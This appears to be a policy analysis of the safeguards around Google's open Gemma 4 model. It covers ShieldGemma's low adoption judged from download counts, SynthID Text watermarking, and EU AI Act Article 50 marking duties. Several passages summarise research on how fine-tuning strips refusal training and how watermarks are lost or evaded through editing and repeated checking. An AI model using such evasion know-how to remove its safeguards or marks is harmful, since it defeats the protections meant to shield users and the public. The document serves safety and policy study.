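In the Gemma 4 model card, Google DeepMind reports test results for content such as hate speech, harassment and instructions for causing harm. The results include neither an assessment against the framework's capability levels nor any claim that ShieldGemma or SynthID Text reduced a risk. Google most likely considered Gemma 4 too limited to reach those levels and relied on training and testing for everything else. It doesn't say this in the card's safety results, although this is probably the most important safety fact about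 an open model.

The framework does not clearly require a full assessment of models like Gemma either. Google promises a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and says it "may" apply a lighter check to other models.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which presents an open-weight safety classifier, relies on earlier estimates of the worst that people could do with the underlying models. OpenAI argues that those estimates still apply because the classifier's extra training included no additional biological or cybersecurity data. Worst-case estimates are the right kind of evidence for open weights. Google's test results for Gemma 4, by contrast, describe the model as released, not as a hostile expert might alter it.

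### Protections inside the weights

Google can also build protections into the model itself. These come with every download, so they apply even if a company never uses the toolkit. But fine-tuning may remove them.

Refusal training, in which a developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, is the most common kind of safeguard. Google trains Gemma this way. The training works well on unaltered copies, where Google DeepMind found few policy violations, but it is fragile. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could undo much of it in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals, though by less.

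Even a careful deployer could weaken Gemma's refusals without noticing. For example, a school that fine-tunes Gemma on old exam papers could make it more willing to answer dangerous questions. ShieldGemma is a separate model that the school's fine-tuning doesn't change, so it can still catch some of the answers that Gemma would have refused to give before.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the refusals last. During training, the developer simulates attempts to alter the model and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported protections that held through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small update of the weights. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found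 that small changes to the tests could make the protections look much weaker, and they warned developers against broad claims.

Filtering the training data has given the best results so far. It keeps a model from learning the knowledge that a refusal would only hide. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text on topics related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, outperforming existing methods applied after the main training by more than a factor of ten. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

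O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or connected the model to a search tool. Filtering also works only where the danger lies in specialised knowledge. No developer could filter out everything that helps with phishing, because a phishing email uses the same language as an honest one. Developers have to filter the data before training, so Google cannot add this safeguard to copies of Gemma 4 that people already have.

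Google filters Gemma's training data. According to the Gemma 4 model card, it removed child sexual abuse material, some personal information, and other content for quality and safety reasons. Google does not say in that list whether it removed specialised knowledge about weapons, the kind of filtering that *Deep Ignorance* tested.

Developers can also train a watermark into a model's weights. Unlike SynthID Text, such a watermark would appear whatever software ran the model. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is possible by training models to imitate the output of watermarked models. The learned watermark was easy to detect in many cases. But the models needed far more examples to learn watermarks that barely distort the text, the type Google uses in Gemini, and they lost the watermark when the researchers fine-tuned them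 on normal text.

In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether several such methods survive fine-tuning, merging two models, and compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware, all common changes that developers make for innocent reasons. They concluded that none of the existing methods was durable enough. Such a watermark could still mark text from the many people who run Gemma unmodified, but it would miss much of the text from customised versions, even when nobody had tried to remove it.

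## How many developers use the tools?

Nobody knows how many developers use ShieldGemma or SynthID Text, because Google can't see what runs on other people's machines. Public download counts suggest that developers download ShieldGemma far less often than Gemma itself. Even those counts are probably too high, because automated software seems to account for most of ShieldGemma's downloads on Ollama. SynthID Text is widely used on hosted models, but download counts can't show who has turned it on for open models.

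### What a download count measures

A developer has adopted one of these tools when a live product uses it to check users' messages or mark the text they receive. Download counts measure adoption poorly. If the school behind the homework chatbot downloaded ShieldGemma once and ran it all year, it would add one to the count, while a software company that downloaded it to a new test server every night would add 365, even if the filter never checked a real message.

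Some use goes unrecorded. For example, a company can download a model once and copy it to 50 of its own servers. Hugging Face says its figures cover only activity on its own site and miss private deployments, according to TNW's technology news report *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads*.

Google's download figures for Gemma are just as hard to interpret. Google reported 400 million downloads when it released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, and Farabet and Lacombe reported a billion on 20 August. That is 600 million in 20 weeks, after 400 million in the first two years. Gemma 4 may have been very popular, or automated software may have downloaded it repeatedly. TNW notes that Google has not published its method or a breakdown by model, year or platform. A Google engineer said the total excludes Gemma's integrations in Android and Chrome.

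That billion covers several years and unnamed platforms, so dividing ShieldGemma's downloads on one site by it would be misleading. A fair ratio requires two counts from the same site on the same date, which Ollama's library provides.

### Why did ShieldGemma's downloads jump in 2026?

Ollama publishes a running total of downloads, which it calls pulls, for each model in its library. The text version of ShieldGemma had 13,100 pulls around the end of 2024. By June 2026, Ollama's *shieldgemma:27b-q5_K_M* page listed a total of 880,300.

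| Date | Total pulls | Average monthly gain since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2024 | 13,100 | |
| About September 2025 | 55,600 | 5,000 |
| February 2026 | 263,700 | 42,000 |
| May 2026 | 864,300 | 200,000 |
| June 2026 | 880,300 | 16,000 |

The jump after Ollama's February figure isn't clear evidence that Google's release of Gemma 4 in April 2026 brought new deployers looking for a filter, because models that few people still discuss gained just as much. The next table compares Ollama's lists from about September 2025 and from May 2026. Each version is a separate download, often the same model compressed to a different degree.

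| Model | Versions | September 2025 | May 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 49 | 55,600 | 864,300 | 808,700 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 33 | 79,200 | 934,800 | 855,600 |
| Llama Pro | 33 | 57,600 | 856,000 | 798,400 |
| Yarn Mistral | 33 | 56,100 | 850,900 | 794,800 |
| Mathstral | 17 | 53,500 | 516,500 | 463,000 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 10 | 36,100 | 314,000 | 277,900 |
| Command R7B Arabic | 5 | 17,600 | 187,200 | 169,600 |

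Among these models, the gain depends mostly on the number of versions. Mistral-OpenOrca and CodeGeeX4 have 17 versions, like Mathstral. Each started with more than three times as many pulls as Mathstral but gained almost the same number, 464,000 and 469,000 respectively. Above about 32 versions, the gains of little-used models level off at around 800,000.

Software that went through Ollama's library and fetched every version it found, perhaps up to a limit, would produce this pattern, but people choosing models for their products would not. ShieldGemma gained only 10,000 to 14,000 more pulls than Llama Pro and Yarn Mistral, too small a difference to show real demand.

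The pull counts for IBM's classifier, Granite Guardian, support the same conclusion. The copy of Granite Guardian 3.0 in Ollama's main library had 314,000 pulls in May 2026. IBM had also uploaded the model in the same two sizes under its own account, and IBM's *Granite guardian models* showed 11 pulls for that copy. IBM offered the newer versions only outside the main library, where 3.1 had 57 pulls and 3.2 had 683. Developers who deliberately chose IBM's classifier would have had good reason to take a newer version.

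The September 2025 total is therefore a better guide to interest in ShieldGemma, although it may include some automated pulls. At that time, the main Gemma models (Gemma, Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n) had 29.1 million pulls, about 520 for every pull of ShieldGemma. By May 2026, with Gemma 4 included, the ratio had fallen to 87 to one, mainly because automated pulls increased ShieldGemma's small total by a much larger proportion.

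This doesn't mean that one Gemma product in 520 has a filter, because many people pull Gemma for their own use and some developers use ShieldGemma to check other companies' models. Large deployers may also run their models with other software. The 55,600 pulls would mean 556 live products if one pull in 100 led to a product, and 5,560 if one in ten did.

### Do other companies' classifiers do better?

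Meta's classifier was even further behind its chat models. These are the Ollama totals from about September 2025.

| Company | Classifier | Chat models | Chat pulls per classifier pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | ShieldGemma: 55,600 | Gemma, Gemma 2, 3 and 3n: 29.1 million | 520 |
| Meta | Llama Guard 3: 79,200 | Llama 3.1 and 3.2: 136.8 million | 1,730 |
| IBM | Granite Guardian 3.0: 36,100 | Granite 3.0, both types: 201,200 | 6 |

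IBM's ratio looks much better, but mainly because few people pulled its chat models. With totals this small, automated pulls could also make up much of both numbers.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced a classifier, released on 29 October 2025, that applies whatever policy the developer writes. It had 138,600 pulls on Ollama by May 2026, far fewer than ShieldGemma, but it has only three versions. At the rate for Command R7B Arabic, about 34,000 automated pulls per version, automated pulls would account for about 100,000 of the total, leaving nearly 40,000 other pulls in about six months. This rough estimate suggests more real interest than ShieldGemma attracted over the same months.

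On LM Studio, another program for running models on a personal computer, gpt-oss-safeguard had about 16,500 downloads by September 2026. The smaller model had 8,200 (LM Studio's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*) and the larger had 8,300 (LM Studio's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*). The larger model has almost six times as many parameters, and OpenAI designed it to fit on an H100, an expensive data-centre chip. The smaller model should be well ahead if most of these downloads came from people who meant to run the models at home.

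A popularity ranking based on Ollama pulls can mislead because it omits Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, however many developers use it. Qwen (2025) released Qwen3Guard through Hugging Face and ModelScope, and it was not in Ollama's library in May 2026.

Small samples can even reverse the classifiers' ranking. The Hugging Face page *Guard* lists compressed copies of several classifiers that one user had uploaded. In March 2025, two of the ShieldGemma copies had a total of 156 downloads and two copies of Llama Guard 3 had 23, although Llama Guard 3 was ahead on Ollama.

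In September 2025, the three classifiers in the table, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian, had about 171,000 pulls combined on Ollama. Llama 2 Uncensored, a version of Meta's model that an outside developer had altered to have fewer restrictions, had 1.3 million. It had been available for longer, but the size of the gap suggests that many Ollama users want a model that refuses less.

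### The image classifier

ShieldGemma 2 had 3,346 downloads on Hugging Face in one month of spring 2026. Google's model page on the site listed 57 fine-tuned versions published by developers. These versions are the best public sign of serious interest, because someone who adapts a classifier usually has a use in mind. But one person can upload many versions, and some may be coursework or experiments. Only one demonstration app on Hugging Face used the model, and none of the companies that run models through the site offered it.

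The numbers are even lower on Replicate, a website that runs models for a fee, which it estimates at $0.00098 per run for ShieldGemma 2. Google's page for the model there showed a total of 55 runs in April 2025 and 259 by March 2026.

That is far too few for even one busy product to have relied on Replicate, but it is weak evidence about use elsewhere. Deployers can run the model on their own servers, and those that check private photographs have good reason to. A school that did so could check more images in a morning than Replicate had processed in a year, and those checks would not appear in any public count.

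Figures from AIKosh, the Indian government's model repository, have the same limitation. In May 2026, its *ShieldGemma-9b* page showed 232 views and no downloads, and its page for Google's image classifier showed four downloads. Indian developers can get the same files from Hugging Face.

ShieldGemma 2 is also harder to find than Google suggested at launch. Kurniawan and colleagues wrote that every tool that supports Gemma 3, such as Ollama, also supports ShieldGemma 2. Fourteen months later, ShieldGemma's entry in Ollama's main library still offered only the three text models. A skilled developer could add the image model by hand, but someone who only searched the library would probably give up.

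### Who uses SynthID Text?

SynthID Text has far more confirmed use than ShieldGemma, nearly all of it on hosted models. Google has watermarked text in the Gemini app since 2024 and now says it also watermarks text from the Gemini API. Anthropic has announced a version of the method for future Claude models. Each company decides for all its users, so one decision adds the watermark to a large amount of text.

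Developers who run open models can turn on the SynthID Text watermark in Hugging Face's Transformers library, where it has been available since October 2024. Everyone who installs Transformers gets the code, so the library's download count doesn't measure how many developers use the watermark. Outsiders can't identify users by examining text either, because detecting the watermark requires each deployer's secret key.

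Many people run Gemma without Transformers. By May 2026, the main Gemma models had been pulled 75.3 million times from Ollama, which is separate software and would need its own version of the watermark.

Deployers also have little to gain from turning on SynthID Text. It hardly slows the model, but they have to keep the keys safe, train a detector and answer questions from people who want a text checked. Most of the benefit goes to others, such as a teacher or an editor who wants to know where a text came from. A school that runs its own chatbot is an exception, because its teachers would use the detector.

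### What do Gemma's best-known users need?

Farabet and Lacombe name several organisations that use Gemma in products, but mention none of Google's safety tools. Most of these products would gain little from ShieldGemma. NASA and two startups run Gemma in orbit to analyse images and route communications between satellites. The public doesn't send messages to these models, so there is no abuse to filter.

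India's National Health Authority uses Gemma 4 to convert medical reports into a standard format in Aarogya Setu 2.0, a health app with more than 100 million downloads on Android. The serious risks are a wrong dose or a missing allergy, which none of ShieldGemma's policies covers. The All India Institute of Medical Sciences uses the medical version of Gemma to support outpatient triage, where bad medical judgement is also a greater risk than hate speech.

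A content filter matters more when strangers can talk to the model freely. Farabet and Lacombe also mention educational hubs for places without internet access. A developer building a hub with a chatbot for children would have good reason to use ShieldGemma.

Singapore's government needed a classifier and used Gemma itself. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, use small Gemma models to detect scams in private chats. The models run on people's own devices, so the chats never go to a server.

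ShieldGemma would have been a poor fit for this job because its standard policies do not cover scams. It is also weak on long conversations, and a scammer may spend weeks building trust before asking for money. Singapore's system serves as a safety classifier, but its use does not show up in ShieldGemma's download counts.

Public lists are little help in finding products that use ShieldGemma. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* listed no use cases for it in June 2026, but it relies on people to submit them. Mozilla.ai includes ShieldGemma in its library of safety filters, which makes it easier to install but does not show that anyone runs it in a product. Companies also have a reason not to name their filters, since attackers could then practise on the same ones.

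### Has Google kept ShieldGemma up to date?

In August 2026, Google's documentation still listed only two versions of ShieldGemma, a text version that uses Gemma 2 and an image version that uses Gemma 3. Google's toolkit page listed the same two in January, and so did Google DeepMind's product page, *ShieldGemma 2*, in July. Kurniawan and colleagues had hoped to add smaller sizes and more kinds of harm to the image version, but 17 months later none of these pages listed any such additions.

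Google has kept adding to the rest of the Gemma family. By April 2026, Hugging Face's list of Google's collections included newer Gemma models for translation, calling other software and searching text by meaning, as well as a second version of the research tool Gemma Scope.

ShieldGemma 1 can still check Gemma 4's answers, but it lacks the improvements other classifiers have made over two years. Qwen3Guard works in many languages and can check an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents a single 3B model that handles both text and images, whereas Google's users need two models.

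The lack of updates may also discourage cautious organizations, because a hospital or bank that chose ShieldGemma would have to maintain a safety model as well as its own product.

### Why do so few developers seem to use ShieldGemma?

Poor test results can't explain ShieldGemma's slow start, because most of them came from rivals' papers from September 2025 onwards. By then ShieldGemma had been available for more than a year and Google's own tests had placed it ahead of its competitors, yet it had only 55,600 pulls on Ollama. The later results do give developers a reason to choose another classifier now.

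The licence is probably a minor cause too. Gemma 2 came with the same type of licence, yet it had 7.4 million pulls on Ollama by September 2025, 133 times as many as ShieldGemma. On Hugging Face, developers have to log in and accept the terms, but Google grants access immediately. The licence matters more to a company whose lawyers approved Gemma 4 because it came under Apache 2.0. For that company, gpt-oss-safeguard has an advantage because it is also under Apache 2.0.

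Google offers the text version of ShieldGemma only in English, so it is a doubtful choice for developers building a chatbot in Hindi or Malay. Developers could still use it in a very large number of English-language products.

Cost probably matters more in a busy product. Hugging Face's *shieldgemma-9b* lists an early discussion about processing texts in batches, which can make each check cheaper. ShieldGemma needs a separate run for each policy, so checking one short exchange against four policies takes about 4,000 tokens. Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* lists a price of $0.484 per million input tokens for Meta's classifier. At the same price, checking a million such exchanges with ShieldGemma would cost about $1,900. A classifier that covered all four policies in one run, with instructions of the same length, would cost about $480.

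A large company could afford either sum, but for a small free app, $1,900 could be more than the chatbot costs to run. Developers can also avoid running the classifier themselves. NVIDIA has offered ShieldGemma 9B on its own servers, and Google's model card there describes it as ready for commercial use.

The numbers are probably low because most people who download a model don't need a filter and aren't required to add one. Someone who runs Gemma on a laptop to summarise their own notes has nobody to protect from its output. Google's terms do not require a classifier, and Gemma already refuses many harmful requests without one. This would also explain why the numbers for Meta's classifier are so far below those for its chat models, even though that classifier has a different licence from ShieldGemma and covers every harm in one run.

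This explanation fits Ollama's users better than it fits businesses, because many people use Ollama to run models for themselves. A company with a public chatbot has users to protect, and accuracy, languages and running costs probably matter more to its choice of filter. Learning how such companies decide would require asking a representative sample which filters they run, which they rejected and why. The sample should include companies that run no filter, because a classifier's download count excludes them.

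## Must people who run open models watermark their text under EU law?

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires companies that offer a text-generating product in the EU to mark its text as machine-made, even if they built the product on an open model. This gives many Gemma developers their first legal reason to turn on a watermark. Google has no such duty as the publisher of Gemma's weights, and people who run Gemma purely for themselves almost certainly have none either. Article 50 does not require a filter such as ShieldGemma, because it deals with identifying AI output, not with harmful content.

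Under Article 50(2), the text must carry a mark that software can read, and people must be able to detect that an AI generated it. Both the mark and the detection must work well "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026; C(2026) 5054) say that a mark without a means of detection does not comply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means, but the Commission wrote them partly to guide regulators.

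### Who counts as the provider?

The duty falls on the provider, which is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name. This applies even if the system is free. In the Act, a "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. This is a narrower meaning than someone who runs a model in a product.

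Suppose the online pharmacy with the customer-service assistant is in the EU. It built the assistant on Gemma 4 and offers it under its own name, so it is the provider. It is also a deployer because it uses the assistant.

| Situation | Who must mark the text? |
|---|---|
| The pharmacy builds an assistant on Gemma | The pharmacy |
| A contractor builds it, and the pharmacy offers it under its own name | The pharmacy |
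| The pharmacy uses a software company's branded assistant | The software company |
| A customer runs Gemma at home for private use | Almost certainly nobody |

A company can also become a provider by changing someone else's product. If the pharmacy trained a software company's assistant on new data and put it into service under its own name, the European Commission would treat the pharmacy as the provider of a new system.

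The Act's duty also applies to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output, although unforeseeable or unauthorised use there is not enough on its own.

### Does an open-source licence remove the duty?

The Act exempts open-source AI systems from most of its rules, but not from Article 50. A developer who gives away a complete chat program that uses Gemma must therefore mark the text it generates, just like a company that sells one.

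The Commission says Article 50 doesn't cover open-source models, software or data unless they amount to an AI system themselves. This exclusion applies to Gemma 4's weights, which can't generate text until someone adds software to run them. Google released earlier Gemma models under its own terms instead of an open-source licence, but the result should be the same because Article 50 applies to systems, not models.

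The Commission encourages model makers to add marks anyway, to help the companies that build on their models. Google did roughly this when it made SynthID Text open source, but it left each developer to decide whether to turn the watermark on.

### Which text needs a mark?

The duty covers most of what people use a chatbot for, including answers, summaries and rewritten text. The guidelines exclude several other kinds of output:

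- corrections of grammar and spelling
- translations
- source code, including comments that form part of it
- single words, image captions and labels
- messages that only machines read
- a model's intermediate reasoning

Some internal business tools also need no mark. To qualify, a tool must produce strictly technical output that only a limited group of professionals may see, and the company must have safeguards that keep the output inside the company. A factory's maintenance assistant could qualify, but the pharmacy's assistant could not, because customers read its answers.

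These exceptions suit SynthID Text fairly well, since code and corrected punctuation carry little watermark anyway. But the law does cover short factual summaries, which also carry little watermark.

The exception for translation also means that text can legally lose its watermark. If a customer has another company's chatbot translate a watermarked answer into Polish, the translation destroys the watermark, and the other company doesn't have to add a new one.

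### When did the duty begin?

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus gave generative systems on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking and detection rules. Both dates have now passed, so the pharmacy must comply no matter when it launched its assistant.

The extra four months did not apply to the separate rule that chatbots must tell people they are talking to an AI. Providers do not have to mark text their systems generated before 2 August.

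### What does the Code of Practice require for text?

The Act doesn't name a technique, so most of the practical detail comes from the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June 2026. Signatories must take some of its measures and are only encouraged to take others. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July.

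Providers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply. Others can use different methods, but the European Commission says that they must prove these are adequate and that different national authorities will judge them case by case.

The Code requires signatories to put an imperceptible watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens, although detection is less reliable at that length than in very long text. It exempts "very short text", which in context appears to mean anything up to that limit. A watermark alone is enough for plain text because plain text can't carry metadata, which is information stored alongside the content. PDFs, Word files and web pages can, so they also need digitally signed metadata.

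The Commission's exception for short output is much narrower than the Code's, and its examples are single words and captions. A signatory that leaves a 150-token answer unmarked can point to the Code. A company that hasn't signed would have to argue that marking such an answer isn't technically feasible or worth the cost.

Signatories must offer a free way to check for the mark, as a public specification, a program or an online service. If the detector is expensive to run, those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but never regulators, journalists, researchers or schools. For plain text, signatories may limit access to verified experts until more reliable detectors exist, because a misleading result could do harm.

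Under the Code, the mark should survive ordinary changes such as swapped words, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Signatories must also test it against attempts to remove it or copy it into other text. SynthID Text is weak against paraphrasing and translation, but the Code requires robustness only as far as it is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. It sets no minimum share of paraphrased texts that a detector must catch.

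By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors interoperable, so that people can check a text without trying every company's detector separately. They can use a standard method for passing queries to the right detector, a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use, a shared detector, or something comparable. Signposts are easier to add to an image or PDF than to plain text, which has no separate place to store one.

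### What happened to the rule for open models?

JD Supra's *EU AI Act* describes a first draft that would have put more of the burden on model makers. It suggested that open-weight models should carry marks encoded in their weights during training. Gemma's text would then have been marked no matter what software ran the model.

The civil-society group WITNESS wanted to keep this measure. In its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026), it argued that private and informal use of open weights would otherwise carry no obligation at any point, and that people who spread disinformation would face "zero friction". It said the concerns about feasibility were real but could be addressed, and that the measure was lawful. It proposed that model makers add the mark during training, that developers who fine-tune the model preserve it where they can, and that websites that distribute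 models check that it is still there or add one.

In the final Code by Bontcheva and colleagues, signatories that provide models are "encouraged to implement watermarking at the model level" and to make it easy for others to use, but they are not required to do so. Signatories that release a system or model under an open-source licence need only recommend in the documentation that users leave metadata marks in place, while other signatories must prohibit people from deliberately removing them.

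WITNESS is right about the gap, but its remedy depends on watermarks in the weights, and Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues found that these do not yet reliably survive fine-tuning. A mandatory watermark would therefore have affected careless users of Gemma more than people who spread disinformation. The Commission's guidelines also weaken the legal case for such a rule because they place models outside Article 50.

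### When can a provider rely on the model maker's mark?

A provider may use a mark that the model's maker or another company adds, as long as the mark meets the Act's requirements. The provider remains responsible for showing that it does. If the provider also relies on someone else's detector, it must make sure that the detector complies and presents its results clearly.

This condition is a problem for companies that build on hosted Gemini because, as Google staff confirmed in *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, no public tool can check its text for the watermark. Article 50(2) requires AI-generated text to be both marked and detectable. A company that relies on this watermark can point to it for the first requirement but may struggle to meet the second.

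Gemma providers have the opposite problem. They have no ready-made mark to rely on, but they can build a detector without waiting for Google.

The free software also makes it harder to argue that marking text is impossible. The Commission treats technical feasibility as objective, so it does not depend on a company's own resources. A provider that runs Gemma in software without SynthID Text could argue that watermarking isn't feasible in its set-up, but a regulator might well ask why it can't switch to software that includes it.

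### What would the pharmacy have to do?

If the pharmacy decides to follow the Code, it can use SynthID Text for the watermark and some of the detector's code, but it has to do the rest itself.

| Task | What SynthID Text provides | What the pharmacy must add |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Software that adds the watermark | Secret keys and suitable model settings |
| Detection | Open-source scoring code | A tested detector, somewhere to run it and control over access |
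| Robustness | Some resistance to light editing | Its own tests, including paraphrasing and translation |
| Interoperability | Nothing ready-made for this | A shared detector or a standard connection |
| Records | Published research and documentation | A description of its own measures and test results |
| Upkeep | Nothing | A way to keep checking old text |

The pharmacy sends 10,000 answers a month, of which perhaps 1,500 are longer than 200 tokens. It would turn on the watermark for all of them, because SynthID Text marks each word as the model writes it, before anyone knows how long the answer will be.

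The pharmacy also has to leave random sampling on, even if it would prefer to word answers about deliveries the same way every time. Searchable records of every answer would not replace the watermark, because the Code accepts them only as a supplement to one.

An online detection service would be safer than a downloadable detector, because anyone who took the detector apart could find the secret keys. The European Commission eventually wants secure detectors that run on people's own devices and work for every provider, which would be difficult with SynthID Text's present design.

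The pharmacy must delete each submitted text right after checking it. This matters because a customer might paste in an answer that mentions an illness. If the pharmacy opens the detector to everyone, it should also limit how often each person can check a text. Otherwise someone could keep editing a text and checking it until the watermark disappeared.

Before launch and regularly afterwards, the pharmacy has to measure how often its detector is wrong on texts of different lengths and kinds. *Watermarks Without Verification* reported 39% recall for 200-token passages. At that rate, the detector would miss 915 of 1,500 answers of that length. The Code allows for weaker detection in plain text but does not specify how weak is acceptable, so the pharmacy can't know in advance whether a regulator would accept 39%.

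The Code lets small companies keep simpler records. For open-source tools, the pharmacy only has to note that it relies on them and add whatever the public documentation leaves out. That should save it much of the work of describing how SynthID Text works, but Google's published tests can't show how well the watermark works in answers about parcels and refunds.

**Upkeep** could become the most troublesome task. If the pharmacy replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise text that the assistant marked earlier. If the pharmacy changes its keys every year, then after five years the detector has to try five sets of keys on each text, which raises a 1% false positive rate to about 4.9% unless the pharmacy sets a stricter threshold.

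Changing the model causes a similar problem if the new model splits text into tokens differently, because the detector needs the old method to read the old watermark. If the pharmacy closes and nobody replaces its detector, it must give the detector to the authorities.

Most of this work takes as much effort for a small business as for a large one. A large company can spread the cost of a detector over millions of users, but the pharmacy would have to build one that perhaps nobody would ever use. A shared detector would probably suit it better, and the Code requires any group of signatories that sets one up to let small companies join.

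### Who has signed, and what do the critics say?

The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories on 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of the 266 signatories, 103 had signed the section for providers. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and many small companies. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, is not on the list.

Model makers can also sign the Code of Practice, although Article 50(2) does not bind them. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), the company's July announcement, presents SynthID as part of Google's work on transparency but does not mention Gemma. Google's signature matters for its own products, such as the Gemini app, but it does not add a watermark to text from downloaded copies of Gemma.

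Google signed with reservations. Massin warned that more rules could work against the EU's aim of simplifying regulation while the technology is still changing, and that many overlapping labels could confuse people. The concern about labels hardly applies to text watermarks, because readers can't see them. The concern about complexity is more convincing for a company like the pharmacy, which has far fewer lawyers and engineers than Google.

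The European Commission attributes the extra work to the Act, not the Code. Its question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, states that the Code adds no obligations and reduces administrative work for signatories. That is legally correct, but it won't reassure a small provider that finds the Act itself too demanding. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, will review the Code at least every two years.

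### Who enforces the rule?

National authorities supervise most providers, including the pharmacy. The AI Office supervises companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, as Google does with the Gemini app. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. If the pharmacy has a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine is €120,000. A large retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

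Regulators have had four months to examine new systems but only a few days for older ones that used the full transition period. When they examine text systems, they will have to decide whether a detector that misses most 200-token answers is reliable enough.
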